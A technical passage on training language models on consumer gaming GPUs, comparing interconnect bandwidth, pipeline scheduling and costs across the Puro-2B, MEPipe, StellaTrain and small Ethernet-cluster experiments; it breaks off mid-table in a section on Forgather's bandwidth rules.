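In August 2026, Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Pengcheng Laboratory published Puro-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model they trained from scratch on RTX 5090 gaming cards. The cards had the same cap as any hobbyist's, but the network between machines was much faster than commodity Ethernet. Each machine had two processors, eight cards and a 400 gigabit InfiniBand connection, which can carry 50 gigabytes per second in each direction. On a network that fast, the cap is much more likely to slow training than in the worked example.

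Training ran in two phases. In the first, 24 cards in three machines processed 439 billion tokens in 10.4 days. The team then obtained more cards, and 96 cards in 12 machines processed another 960 billion tokens in 7.2 days. The finished model averaged 57.8 per cent over 15 standard tests. Two similar-sized models that Alibaba released in 2024, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged 55.1 and 60.7 per cent.

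The team puts the cost at $6,891, or 22,514 card-hours at about $0.31 each. Nvidia's licence terms restrict renting out 5090s, so there is no large public rental market, and the team calculated the hourly rate by spreading its own hardware and electricity costs over five years. The total covers only the cards' time in the final run. It excludes data preparation, trial experiments, failed runs, storage, networking and researchers' pay, according to the model card, thu-pacman's *Puro-2B-Base*. The networking exclusion matters here because a 400 gigabit network is one of the things that distinguishes this cluster from a group of gaming computers.

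### Bandwidth with and without the restrictions

The restrictions on peer-to-peer access and GPUDirect RDMA are imposed by software, and modified drivers have removed both. Luo and colleagues measured how fast the cards exchanged data with and without the restrictions. The all-reduce figures are bus bandwidths.

| Measurement | Restricted (GB/s) | Lifted (GB/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from one card to another | 31.5 | 56 | 1.8 times |
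| Copies in both directions at once, total | 32 | 111 | 3.5 times |
| All-reduce, eight cards in one machine | 14.75 | 27.34 | 1.9 times |
| All-reduce, four cards on one processor | 16.33 | 46.31 | 2.8 times |
| All-reduce, 24 cards in three machines | 8.87 | 19.93 | 2.2 times |

Host staging carries a total of about 32 gigabytes per second between two cards, whether the data flows one way or both ways. In an all-reduce, every card sends and receives at the same time, so each direction gets about half of that. This probably explains why the restricted all-reduce figures inside a machine are close to 16 gigabytes per second.

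Once peer-to-peer access works, the link between the two processors becomes the bottleneck. Four cards on one processor reach 46 gigabytes per second, but eight cards across two processors reach only 27. With host staging, the layout of the cards hardly affects speed, because the staged copies are already slower than the link between the processors.

The last row matters most for training across machines, because the 24-card test measures the whole route that gradients take, including the hops between cards inside each machine. In both states it is slower than the eight-card test, even though the network can carry 50 gigabytes per second. The slow part is therefore somewhere between the cards and the network adapter. Each machine has one adapter, attached to one processor, so half the cards reach it through the other processor. Luo and colleagues expect that an adapter on each processor would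 raise the figure further. NCCL could then also use the adapters for traffic inside the machine. Hu and colleagues describe how it sometimes avoids the link between processors by sending data out through one adapter and back in through the other.

Without GPUDirect RDMA, the three machines exchanged data at 8.87 gigabytes per second, or 71 gigabits per second. A good 100 gigabit network could carry that, so a builder who leaves the restriction in place gets little from paying for a 400 gigabit network, at least with one adapter per machine.

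The 8.87 figure may make the standard driver look better than it is. The paper presents GPUDirect RDMA as a second step after peer-to-peer access, so the machines in this test probably already had peer-to-peer access. With the standard driver, staged traffic between the cards would compete with the network traffic. The paper gives no 24-card figure for that case.

However, these results are for NCCL's standard routines. Schultheis and Alistarh improved on those routines for restricted cards inside one machine, but their result doesn't show how much of the gap between machines better software could close.

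GPUDirect RDMA also makes no difference to the smallest messages. For these, NCCL can use a low-latency protocol that keeps its buffer in main memory, where the CPU can check quickly for new data. According to Hu and colleagues, this rules out GPUDirect RDMA on any card. Gradients travel in large messages, which use a different protocol and benefit fully from GPUDirect RDMA.

### How the team divided the work

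Luo and colleagues chose only methods that put modest demands on the links, and ruled out tensor parallelism. Puro-2B's layers are 2,048 values wide, half the width in the worked example, so tensor parallelism would do half as much arithmetic per byte sent. If the eight cards in a machine shared every layer and computed at the speed the run reached, each would have to send about 180 gigabytes per second for communication to take no longer than computation. That is 12 times the restricted all-reduce bandwidth and almost seven times the bandwidth with peer-to-peer access, so tensor parallelism would have been impractical even without the restriction.

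The Puro-2B team ran pipelines inside each machine and data parallelism across machines. In the first phase, each pipeline used two cards and held one replica, which gave four replicas per machine and 12 across the cluster. In the second phase, each pipeline used four cards, which gave two replicas per machine and 24 across the cluster. The team adapted Nvidia's training software, Megatron Core, which arranges the cards differently by default. They changed the arrangement because the links inside each machine fell furthest short of data-centre hardware, and a pipeline needs little bandwidth from those links.

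The low traffic across pipeline boundaries supports this choice. At 4,096 bytes per token, each pipeline in the second phase passed about 0.26 gigabytes per second across a boundary in each direction. Host staging can carry about 16 gigabytes per second in each direction at once, so the cap would have had almost no effect on this part of the traffic.

The pipeline stages held different numbers of layers but needed similar amounts of time, because the last card in each pipeline also handled the output layer. This layer scores each of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary as the possible next one. The team ran it in 16-bit arithmetic and most of the others in 8-bit, and at the card's rated speeds it takes about as long as nine ordinary layers. In the first phase, the first card held 18 layers and the last held 10. In the second, the first three cards held nine layers each and the last held one.

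Memory also influenced the design, because at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, this model's training state takes about 32 gigabytes, the entire memory of a 5090. The pipeline splits the model across cards, and the optimizer state is also split across replicas.

### From 24 cards to 96

In the first phase, each card sustained a median of 238 TFLOP/s. This is an MFU of about 73 per cent by the team's calculation, which accounts for the mix of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The second phase used four times as many cards, and the median fell to 192 TFLOP/s per card, or 59 per cent by the same calculation. Training was therefore about 3.2 times as fast as in the first phase.

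Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a job extra workers can't speed up limits the total gain. They kept the batch at 1,536 sequences of 4,096 tokens (6.3 million tokens) in both phases, so combining gradients took a larger share of each step on 96 cards.

The longer pipeline is a second likely cause. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* points out that idle time is small only when micro-batches far outnumber stages. Each replica processed two sequences at a time, which made 64 micro-batches for two stages in the first phase and 32 for four stages in the second. The idle share therefore rose from about 1.5 per cent to 8.6 per cent.

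The first phase took 12.9 seconds per step. Perfect scaling would have cut that to 3.2 seconds in the second phase, but steps took 4.1 seconds. By a rough calculation, pipeline idle time accounts for about 0.24 of the extra 0.83 seconds, and combining gradients accounts for another 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, depending on how many bytes the software sends for each parameter. Together they explain between two thirds and all of the slowdown, and small differences between the stages could account for any remainder.

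### What the cap would have cost

The production runs had both restrictions lifted. Luo and colleagues say that the same recipe works with the standard driver at lower bandwidth between machines, but they report no full run under those conditions. Any slowdown from the cap therefore has to be estimated from the time per step, the amount of data each machine sends and the two 24-card bandwidths.

Based on the token counts and running times, the first phase took about 69,750 steps of 6.3 million tokens in 10.43 days, or 12.9 seconds per step. The second took about 152,600 steps in 7.16 days, or 4.06 seconds per step. The model needs about 11.7 billion operations per token, including attention, so the reported speeds of 238 and 192 TFLOP/s per card imply similar step times of 12.9 and 4.0 seconds.

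The amount of data depends on the number of parameters. According to thu-pacman's layer sizes, each of the 28 layers has 50.3 million parameters and the input and output vocabulary tables have 311 million each, for a total of 2.03 billion. Each card holds only part of the model, but the cards in a machine together hold complete replicas and share one adapter. Each machine therefore sends gradients for the whole model, and the all-reduce multiplies that amount of data by 2(n−1)/n, which is 1.83 for 12 replicas and 1.92 for 24.

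With two-byte numbers, each machine sends 7.4 gigabytes per step in the first phase and 7.8 in the second. For the second phase, the calculation is:

restricted: 7.8 / 8.87 = 0.88 seconds

lifted: 7.8 / 19.93 = 0.39 seconds

The difference is 0.49 seconds, or 12 per cent of a 4.06-second step. In the first phase it is 0.47 seconds, but a step takes three times as long, so the difference is only 3.6 per cent of the step.

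The software may send more than two bytes per number. The team says the replicas first send gradients to the cards responsible for them. Those cards adjust the parameters, and the replicas then collect the new values. The two transfers are the two halves of an all-reduce, with the optimizer's work in between. Nvidia's *Distributed Optimizer*, part of the Megatron Core documentation, describes a version that sends each gradient in four bytes and each parameter in two. The table shows this case between the lowest and highest estimates.

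| Gradients and parameters | Extra time per step, 24 cards | Extra time per step, 96 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Two bytes each | 0.47 s (3.6%) | 0.49 s (12%) |
| Four bytes and two bytes | 0.70 s (5.4%) | 0.73 s (18%) |
| Four bytes each | 0.93 s (7.2%) | 0.97 s (24%) |

So if none of the communication overlapped with computing, the cap would have slowed the run by roughly 4 to 7 per cent on 24 cards and 12 to 24 per cent on 96. Over both phases, that would have added 1.2 to 2.5 days to the 17.6-day run, and about $700 to $1,350 at the team's hourly rate.

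Overlapping the transfers with computing would reduce these figures, but probably not by much. As in the worked example, the gradient traffic can overlap only with the last backward pass of a step. That pass lasts roughly 0.13 seconds on 24 cards and 0.07 on 96, although later pipeline stages finish early and can start sending sooner. Collecting the new parameters may not overlap with computing at all. The run used Muon, an optimizer that needs the gradients for a whole layer in one place. In a post about its software for Muon and similar optimizers, Nvidia says that the cards collect parameters immediately after the optimizer step, when there is no computing to overlap with, but that a later version could postpone this to the next forward pass. If Puro-2B's software worked the same way, the cap's effect on this transfer alone would be about 2 per cent on 24 cards and 6 per cent on 96.

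Other uncertainties could raise the estimate. The restricted bandwidth would be lower than 8.87 gigabytes per second if peer-to-peer access was already on during the test, and the team measured it on three machines, not 12. The software may also have sent more data than the table assumes. Nvidia's *core.optimizer.layer wise optimizer* describes a full all-reduce of the gradients, followed by a separate collection of the new parameters. With four-byte gradients and two-byte parameters, that would raise the estimate to 9 per cent on 24 cards and 30 per cent on 96. Luo and colleagues modified this optimizer and describe the exchange that sends less data, so the lower figures are more likely.

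A second restriction on gaming cards makes the link cap look milder. Luo and colleagues note that Nvidia limits the 5090's matrix arithmetic to half the speed the hardware can reach when the card adds up results in 32-bit precision, the usual setting for training. Slower arithmetic gives the links more time to deliver data. At full speed, computing could take as little as half the time, and the percentages in the table could nearly double.

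### The same run on a slower network

On 10 gigabit Ethernet, lifting the restrictions would have made almost no difference. The network carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, about a seventh of the rate the restricted cards reached between machines. The next table estimates how long a training step would take on 96 cards over several networks, using four-byte gradients and two-byte parameters. It assumes that the slowest link limits communication speed and that communication doesn't overlap with computing.

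| Network | Step with cap | Step without cap | Cost of cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabit Ethernet | 12.8 s | 12.8 s | almost none |
| 25 gigabit Ethernet | 7.2 s | 7.2 s | almost none |
| 100 gigabit Ethernet with RDMA | 4.8 s | 4.4 s | 9% |
| 400 gigabit InfiniBand | 4.8 s | 4.1 s | 18% |

The 100 gigabit row needs network equipment that supports RDMA. On ordinary 100 gigabit equipment, the gain from lifting the cap would be smaller.

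The run took 17.6 days. It would have taken about 40 days on 10 gigabit Ethernet, or about 19.4 days on the team's own network with the cap in place. Going from 24 cards to 96 made training 3.2 times as fast in the real run, but would have made it only 1.7 times as fast on 10 gigabit Ethernet.

At this batch size, the cap limits how far the cluster can grow more than it slows 24 cards. If the measured bandwidths held for more machines, combining gradients would take as long as the computation once the cluster reached about 27 machines (roughly 215 cards) with the cap, or 60 machines (roughly 480 cards) without it. On 10 gigabit Ethernet, this happens with fewer than four machines.

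Memory also limits model size. Luo and colleagues chose a two-billion-parameter model partly to suit the 5090's memory and links, and trained it on about 700 tokens per parameter, far more than the Chinchilla ratio of 20. They say a larger model or cluster would need a new plan for memory and communication, and that the cards' 32 gigabytes of memory could become the bottleneck.

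## MEPipe: 64 RTX 4090 cards against 32 A100s

Puro-2B was small enough to fit on two cards. Larger models need more memory, which is limited on a gaming card, and some of the usual ways of saving it send more data over the links. In *MEPipe*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a way to save memory without this extra traffic on models of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. They then compared their cluster of RTX 4090s with a cluster of A100 data-centre cards, which have NVLink. The team, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, presented the work at EuroSys, a computer systems conference.

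| | RTX 4090 cluster | A100 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 8 | 4 |
| Cards | 64 | 32 |
| Memory per card | 24 GB | 80 GB |
| Link inside the machine, one way | PCIe 4.0, 32 GB/s | NVLink, 300 GB/s |
| Network | 100 gigabit InfiniBand | 800 gigabit InfiniBand |
| Price per machine | $30,000 | $150,000 |

The paper doesn't mention a modified driver, so the 4090s presumably had no peer-to-peer access. The models were versions of Llama 2 with two layers removed to even out the work between cards. In the main comparison, each training step processed 128 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 524,000 tokens.

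### Why a pipeline strains 24 gigabytes

Sun and colleagues ruled out tensor parallelism because the 4090 has no NVLink, and chose pipeline parallelism. Each pipeline boundary in the 13-billion-parameter model carried only about 0.12 gigabytes per second in each direction, according to the formula in the worked example.

A card must keep the activations from each forward pass until the matching backward pass uses them. In the standard schedule, called 1F1B (one forward, one backward), cards alternate between the two kinds of pass once the pipeline is full. With eight stages, the first card starts eight sequences before any gradients come back to it, so it has to store activations for all eight. Because it holds an eighth of the layers, that equals the activations of the whole model for one sequence. Adding stages leaves fewer parameters on each card, but the first card's activation total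 stays the same, as *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) points out.

Luo, Gao and colleagues put the activations of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model at 68 gigabytes for one sequence of 16,000 tokens. Activations grow in proportion to sequence length, so 4,096 tokens need about 17 gigabytes. That leaves about seven gigabytes on a 4090 for parameters, gradients and optimizer records. A model with 13 billion parameters needs more memory for all of these, as well as for activations.

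One remedy for the shortage of memory is to discard most activations and recompute them in the backward pass. Sun and colleagues say this saves 90 per cent of the activation memory but adds a third to the computation. Another remedy is context parallelism, which splits each sequence across several cards. The cards then have to exchange intermediate results in every layer, which adds traffic to the links.

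One test shows how much that traffic can slow training. The team trained the 13-billion-parameter model with the 1F1B schedule and 32 sequences per step, first splitting each sequence over two cards and then over four. Splitting over four cut the pipeline's theoretical idle time from 47 to 30 per cent, which should have shortened each step from 3.2 seconds to about 2.5. Instead, a step took 3.8 seconds. Most of the loss probably came from communication. Cards also compute less efficiently on shorter pieces of text, but cutting sequences into eight pieces without sending anything between cards reduced a layer's speed by only 12.6 per cent.

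### Cutting sequences into slices

MEPipe also cuts sequences into slices, but each card processes all the slices of a sequence in turn. Tokens in a language model depend only on earlier tokens, so a slice needs some intermediate results from the slices before it. The same card already holds those results, so slicing adds no traffic. The backward pass processes the slices in reverse order and can start only after the last slice has gone forward through every stage.

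A small schedule from the paper shows the effect. Four cards each hold a quarter of the model, and four sequences, A to D, are each two slices long. Every pass of one slice through one card takes one unit of time, whether forward or backward. (In practice, backward passes take about twice as long.)

| Time | First card | Last card | Slices stored on first card at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Forward A1, A2, B1, B2, C1 | Idle for three units, forward A1, A2 | 5 |
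| 6–8 | Idle | Backward A2, forward B1, backward A1 | 5 |
| 9–14 | Backward A2, forward C2, backward A1, forward D1, backward B2, forward D2 | Forward B2, backward B2, forward C1, backward B1, forward C2, backward C2 | 5 |
| 15–20 | Backward B1, idle, backward C2, idle, backward C1, idle | Forward D1, backward C1, forward D2, backward D2, backward D1, idle | 2 |
| 21–22 | Backward D2, D1 | Idle | 0 |

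The first card stores at most five slices at a time. Each slice on one card accounts for an eighth of a sequence's activations, so the peak is five eighths of a sequence's activations. With whole sequences, the first card would store a quarter of the activations for each of four sequences, or one full sequence's worth. Slicing also saves time, because the last card can start work sooner. The step takes 22 units, and each card is idle for six of them (27 per cent). With whole sequences, the step would take 28 units, and each card would be idle for 12 of them (43 per cent).

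For p stages, s slices per sequence and n sequences per replica, the two quantities are:

peak activations on the first card = (p + s − 1) / (p × s) of one sequence's total

idle share = (p − 1) / (n × s + p − 1)

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the fastest arrangement used eight stages, four slices and eight replicas, with 16 sequences per replica. By these formulas, slicing cuts peak activation memory to about a third and cuts idle time from 30 to 10 per cent.

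If memory is still short, MEPipe can delay some forward passes until after the first backward pass. In one of the paper's examples, this halves activation memory but raises the idle share by half. Ni and Chen (2026), in *BSIPipe*, describe the method as trading training speed for memory by inserting idle time.

Other researchers had already scheduled slices in similar ways. *Seq1F1B* (2024) alternates forward and backward passes on parts of a sequence, and *SlimPipe* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline method for long sequences that also saves memory. Sun and colleagues timed MEPipe only against schedules that handle whole sequences, so their speed-ups don't show how it compares with the methods most like it.

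### Filling idle time with weight gradients

A backward pass computes gradients with respect to the activations, which the previous stage is waiting for, and gradients with respect to the weights, which the optimizer doesn't need until the end of the step. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (2024) separates the two, so that a card can send the activation gradients on at once and compute the weight gradients when it would otherwise be idle. But the card has to keep the data for the postponed work. The method needed about twice the activation memory of 1F1B to remove nearly all the idle time, and it ran on A100s with 80 gigabytes.

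MEPipe divides the weight-gradient work into individual matrix multiplications and puts them in a queue. Whenever a card is waiting for data from a neighbour, it takes the next multiplication. The first card has no spare memory, so it does this work straight away. Later cards store fewer slices, so they can postpone more of the work and use it to fill much of the idle time at the end of the step.

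The queue also evens out differences in how long slices take. Later slices take longer because their tokens have more earlier text to attend to, although this attention accounts for less than 10 per cent of the computing in a seven-billion-parameter model at 4,096 tokens. The technique improved performance by 9.4 per cent on the 13-billion-parameter model with 64 sequences per step.

### Results on both clusters

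The 64 gaming cards took about as long per step as the 32 A100s.

| Model | Seconds per step, 64 RTX 4090s | Seconds per step, 32 A100s | TFLOP/s per RTX 4090 | TFLOP/s per A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.17 | 3.22 | 111.7 | 220.4 |
| 13 billion | 5.85 | 6.13 | 116.0 | 221.4 |
| 34 billion | 17.04 | 16.17 | 101.5 | 213.9 |

The result depends on the new software. On the 4090s, MEPipe was 1.09 times as fast as the best alternative for the smallest model, 1.36 times for the middle one and 1.22 times for the largest. With the best alternative, a training step of the 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about eight seconds on the 4090s, 30 per cent longer than on the A100s.

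### What explains the two-to-one gap

Each 4090 did about half as much useful arithmetic as an A100, although their advertised 16-bit peaks are similar, at 330 and 312 TFLOP/s. For the 13-billion-parameter model, Sun and colleagues report 35 per cent MFU, or 116 of the advertised 330 TFLOP/s. They attribute the low figure to the way the cards add up results, not to the links.

Like the 5090, the 4090 runs at half speed when it adds up results in 32-bit precision. In its description of the card's architecture, Nvidia lists a peak of 165 TFLOP/s in that setting. It lists 312 TFLOP/s for the A100 with either 16-bit or 32-bit addition. Measurements on 4090s agree with the 165 TFLOP/s figure. For example, a user in the forum thread *Slow fp16 GEMM on 4090* reached 169 TFLOP/s on a large matrix multiplication.

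The next table shows each card's speed as a fraction of its peak with 32-bit addition. The last column shows how much further the 4090s fell behind the A100s than the difference in peaks would predict.

| Model | RTX 4090, share of peak | A100, share of peak | Slowdown left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 68% | 71% | 4% |
| 13 billion | 70% | 71% | 1% |
| 34 billion | 61% | 69% | 12% |

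So slower arithmetic accounts for nearly all of the gap on the two smaller models. The 70 per cent is also close to the 67 per cent MFU that Schultheis and Alistarh reached on four 4090s in one machine.

This comparison is limited by its reliance on rated peaks. If an A100 can reach only 90 per cent of its rated peak in practice, the unexplained slowdown on the 13-billion-parameter model rises from 1 to 12 per cent. The A100s also lost some time to communication and idling, so the 4090s' links may have slowed training even if the difference between the clusters is small.

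The gradient exchange takes the same time whatever the batch size, so step times at different batch sizes put an upper limit on its share of the step without relying on peak figures. On the 13-billion-parameter model, MEPipe took 5.85 seconds for a step with 128 sequences. With 32 sequences, it took about 1.9 seconds, as it was 1.68 times as fast as the best alternative, which took 3.2 seconds. The 96 additional sequences therefore took 3.95 seconds, or 0.041 seconds each. At that rate, 128 sequences take 5.26 seconds, which leaves 0.59 seconds that don't depend on the batch size. That time includes filling and emptying the pipeline, running the optimizer and exchanging gradients, so the exchange took at most about 10 per cent of the 128-sequence step.

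A direct estimate gives about half as much. Each card held about 1.55 billion parameters and had to combine its gradients with those of seven others, so it had to send about 5.4 gigabytes per step. In *4090 48gb*, main-horse measured a bus bandwidth of 17 gigabytes per second across seven 4090s with enlarged memory and the standard driver, more than double the cautious figure of 7 for the 4090 in the worked example. At 17 gigabytes per second, the exchange takes 0.32 seconds, or 5 per cent of the step.

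The estimate assumes that each machine held one stage of all eight replicas, so gradients stayed inside the machine. The paper doesn't describe the layout, but the opposite arrangement, with a complete replica in each machine, doesn't fit the timings. About 43 gigabytes would have left through each network port per step, which would have taken 3.5 seconds when only 0.59 seconds were available.

NVLink would therefore have shortened the step by roughly 5 per cent. As on the RTX 5090s, slow arithmetic makes the cap's effect smaller as a share of the step. If the cards did 32-bit addition at full speed, the same exchange would take nearly 10 per cent of the step.

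The larger gap on the 34-billion-parameter model probably comes from limited memory. That run used 16 stages and four replicas, and exchanging gradients would have taken only about 2 per cent of the 17-second step. Parameters, gradients, optimizer records and working space left only about five gigabytes per card for activations, so the team cut each sequence into 16 slices of 256 tokens, which cards multiply less efficiently than larger pieces. Ni and Chen found the same drawback on data-centre cards, where their slicing method performed worse on short sequences than one that used whole sequences.

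Luo, Gao and colleagues offer further evidence that pipelines work well under the cap. In their fine-tuning tests on a machine with eight 4090s, communication that didn't overlap with computing took less than 1 per cent of the running time, even though the cards had to fetch parameters from main memory throughout training.

### Price, power and failures

At the prices Sun and colleagues give, eight 4090 machines cost $240,000 and four A100 machines cost $600,000. The two clusters train at about the same speed, so they call the 4090s 2.5 times as cost-effective. Adjusting for the measured step times makes the ratio 2.6 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 2.4 for the largest model.

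The result depends on the fivefold difference in price per machine, which the paper describes as typical for October 2024. The paper doesn't say whether the prices include network equipment. If they don't, adding its cost would probably favour the gaming cards, because the A100 cluster's network was eight times as fast per machine.

At rental prices, the 4090 cluster's advantage falls to a factor of about 1.8. Luo, Gao and colleagues list $2.32 an hour for a machine with eight 4090s and $8.16 for one with eight A800s, a version of the A100 with slower NVLink. At those rates, the 4090 cluster would cost $18.56 an hour and a four-machine A800 cluster $32.64.

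The gaming cards also use more electricity. A 4090 is rated at 450 watts and an A100 at 400, and it takes two 4090s to match one A100. Sun and colleagues estimate that, at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the A100s' lower electricity bills would take about 24 years to make up for their higher price. A check with their figures gives a similar answer. The 4090s draw 16 kilowatts more in total, which costs about $14,000 a year, against a price difference of $360,000. This leaves out cooling and the four additional machines. Even if those doubled the difference in running costs, making up the price difference would take about 13 years, which is longer than either card is likely to stay in use.

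MEPipe estimates that hardware failures would waste less than 5 per cent of the time on a thousand 4090s. It bases this on a record of roughly one failure every 12 hours on a thousand A100s, and on newer software that keeps copies of the training state in memory and can restart a job within minutes. It gives no failure rate for the 4090 itself. With five-minute restarts, failures at the A100's rate would waste less than 1 per cent of the time, so the estimate would hold even if 4090s failed several times as often.

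### What the timings leave out

Each test ran for only 100 steps, too few to train a finished model, and the reported time is the average of the last ten. Even for the largest model, 100 steps take less than half an hour. At the measured speeds, full training on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10 days for the 7-billion-parameter model, 34 days for the 13-billion-parameter model and more than eight months for the 34-billion-parameter model.

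Such short tests also can't show whether training stays stable. Sun and colleagues warn that training in FP16, a 16-bit number format with a narrow range, tends to produce numbers too large or too small for the format to hold. Using BF16, a 16-bit format with a wider range, would probably avoid this problem, and Nvidia rates the 4090 at the same speed in both formats.

MEPipe used small batches to imitate larger clusters. Llama 2 used 1,024 sequences per step, and dividing those among 512 cards gives each card as much work as dividing 128 sequences among 64. Likewise, 64 sequences stand for a cluster of 1,024 cards, and 32 for one of 2,048. The smaller batches reproduce the idle time in the pipelines but not all of the communication. In the test, the cards that shared gradients were probably in the same machine. With 2,048 cards and eight stages, there would be 256 replicas, and 32 machines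 would have to combine gradients for each stage over the network. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would add about half a second to a 1.9-second step, even at 100 gigabits per second.

Commodity Ethernet would have slowed the 64-card cluster too. If each machine held one pipeline stage, a machine in the middle of the pipeline would send about 10.7 gigabytes of activations and their gradients per step when training the 13-billion-parameter model. On 25 gigabit Ethernet, the transfer would take 3.4 seconds and could overlap with computing. On 10 gigabit Ethernet, it would take 8.6 seconds, longer than the whole 5.85-second step.

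## Small clusters on ordinary Ethernet

Most laboratories and hobbyists have networks of 1 to 25 gigabits per second, far slower than those in the Puro-2B and MEPipe clusters. Few published experiments train language models on gaming cards over such networks. Recent work tends to use faster networks. *Poseidon* (2026), for example, connects machines with eight RTX 4090s or 3090s at 100 gigabits per second. The main experiments on slower networks use three to ten cards, some of them built for data centres.

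With one card per machine, there is no internal link to cap. *Data Parallelism using standard Ethernet* describes four servers, each with an RTX 3090 and a 10 gigabit connection, training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 25 million parameters. One card took 25 hours. Four cards took 9.1 hours, more than a quarter of that time, because each step spent 234 milliseconds on computing and another 106 milliseconds on exchanging gradients. Sending the gradients in 16 bits instead of 32 cut the time to 7.7 hours. The servers then exchanged gradients only after every second batch, and each used a second 10 gigabit port. By the post's formula, the cards then spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing, up from 69 per cent at first. Image networks like this one are an easy case because they use each parameter many times on a single picture, so they do a lot of computing for every gradient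 they send.

### StellaTrain

Lim, Ye and colleagues (2024) reduced the traffic much further with StellaTrain, a system that uses data parallelism to train one model on consumer cards in separate clusters. They described it in *Accelerating Model Training in Multi-cluster Environments with Consumer-grade GPUs*, presented at SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference.

In StellaTrain, each card copies its gradients to main memory. The computer's processor divides them into blocks of 16 neighbouring values, the amount it fetches from memory at once, and keeps only the blocks with the largest totals. It sends these blocks and their positions to the other machines, and receives the blocks that the others have kept. The optimizer also runs on the processor and changes only the parameters whose gradients were kept. With 99 per cent of the gradients dropped, the optimizer takes 1.34 milliseconds,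 compared with 172 for an ordinary optimizer on the same processor. The new parameters then go back to the card.

The cards don't wait for this to finish. They start the next step with parameters that are up to one update old, although in one image model about 15 per cent of the layers receive their updated parameters in time. A controller adjusts the batch size and the share of gradients to drop as the bandwidth changes. For that model, it dropped 97 per cent of gradients at 1 gigabit per second and 99.5 per cent at 100 megabits per second. Old parameters and missing gradients make each step less useful, but the team found that the model still learned at 82 per cent or more of the normal rate per step.

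The 1 gigabit tests used four RTX 4090s, two 3090s and two 2080 Tis in four machines with two cards each. On three image models of 58 to 139 million parameters, StellaTrain reached the same training loss 14 to 36 times as fast as systems that send every gradient. It was 1.3 to 6.2 times as fast as systems that also compress gradients and allow for cards of different speeds. The paper's largest figure, 257 times, is a comparison with DDP, PyTorch's standard data parallelism, over a 100 megabit connection. DDP gives every card an equal batch, so the 4090s also had to wait for the slower cards.

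Lim and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on a single machine and on the whole cluster. Two 4090s in one machine ran 17.8 iterations per second. The cluster's eight cards ran only 1.58 with DDP but 27.2 with StellaTrain, 53 per cent more than the single machine. Judging by the paper's speeds for each card on image models, the eight cards have nearly three times the computing power of two 4090s, so StellaTrain reached about half the speed of perfect scaling.

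A faster link inside the machines would hardly have helped StellaTrain. The gradients have to reach main memory anyway, because the optimizer runs there, and uploads over PCIe used less than 20 per cent of the available bandwidth. NVLink might have sped up the single machine, but that would have reduced the cluster's advantage.

### Three ways to split GPT-2 over four cards

*You have got a few GPUs, now what?!* (Aceto, Guida and colleagues, CoNEXT workshop, December 2025) reports tests of data, tensor and pipeline parallelism on a "nano-cluster" of two servers with two A40 cards each and a 1 gigabit network. The servers had no NVLink, but the A40 is a data-centre card, so peer-to-peer access over PCIe was probably available. The table shows how many tokens per second the cluster processed with the smallest GPT-2.

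| Method | Two cards in one machine | Two machines, one or two cards each |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 55,000 | 6,000–10,000 |
| Tensor parallelism | 26,000 | 1,460 |
| Pipeline parallelism | 22,000 | 7,000–9,000 |

The tensor parallelism result is close to what the formula in the worked example predicts. This GPT-2 has 12 layers and a width of 768, so two cards sharing every layer must each send about 74 kilobytes per token. A 1 gigabit link can carry that for at most 1,700 tokens per second.

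Data parallelism did badly because the batches were small. The model's 16-bit gradients take about two seconds to cross the network, long enough for one A40 to process about 55,000 tokens. The largest batch was 16 sequences, or about 16,000 tokens if each sequence was GPT-2's full length. With 250,000 tokens per machine, each card would compute for about nine seconds between exchanges, and the network would add only about two seconds. The slides' conclusion that 1 gigabit Ethernet is "insufficient for multi-node training" is true only of batches this small.

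The pipeline result is harder to explain. At 9,000 tokens per second, the activations would use only about 11 per cent of the link in each direction, yet splitting the pipeline between machines cut its speed by more than half. The cause may be GPT-2's vocabulary table, which the model uses at both its input and its output. When the first and last layers are on different machines, the machines must combine the table's gradients at every step. In 32-bit form, these gradients are about 154 megabytes and take 1.2 seconds to send. If that time is added to the time a 16,000-token step took inside one machine, the speed works out to about 8,300 tokens per second, which is within the measured range. Larger batches would help here too.

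Pipeline traffic rose from 174 gigabytes per run with the smallest GPT-2 to 330 gigabytes with the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Traffic less than doubled while the parameter count grew 12-fold, because both the activations and the vocabulary table grow with the model's width.

NVLink would have made little difference to the runs across two machines, where the network was the bottleneck. It could also have added little to data parallelism inside one machine, which was already nearly twice as fast as a single card. Tensor parallelism inside one machine was slower than a single card, but it needed only about 2 gigabytes per second in each direction, a small fraction of what the slot can carry. The slowdown probably came from frequent short waits and smaller matrix multiplications. NVLink would shorten the waits, but the results don't show by how much.

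Rao (2026), in *Performance of Small Language Model Pretraining on FABRIC*, also found that adding a second machine can slow training. The tests used two virtual machines with two workstation or data-centre cards each. With both machines at one site, the fastest method on all four cards trained a medium-sized GPT-2 in 29 minutes. This method combined pipeline parallelism with splitting inside each stage. Two cards in one machine trained the model faster using plain data parallelism.

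Rao's tests also show how much delay matters. A signal took 103 milliseconds between Georgia and Amsterdam, compared with 0.1 milliseconds between machines at one site. Over the longer connection, the combined method needed 100 minutes and data parallelism needed 1,375. Rao doesn't give the bandwidth between the machines or say how the two cards in each machine exchange data, so it's unclear whether a faster internal link would have helped.

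### Forgather's bandwidth rules

The documentation of Forgather, the training program from the worked example, recommends a minimum connection for each method, based partly on its developer's experience with a home network. The table compares these minimums with the worked example's formulas. The data parallelism figures are for two machines with one card each, running at 100 TFLOP/s.

| Method | Forgather's rule | Calculated need |
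|---|---|---|
| Pipeline parallelism | 1 gigabit or more | 1 gigabit for 15,000 tokens per second at a width of 4,096 |
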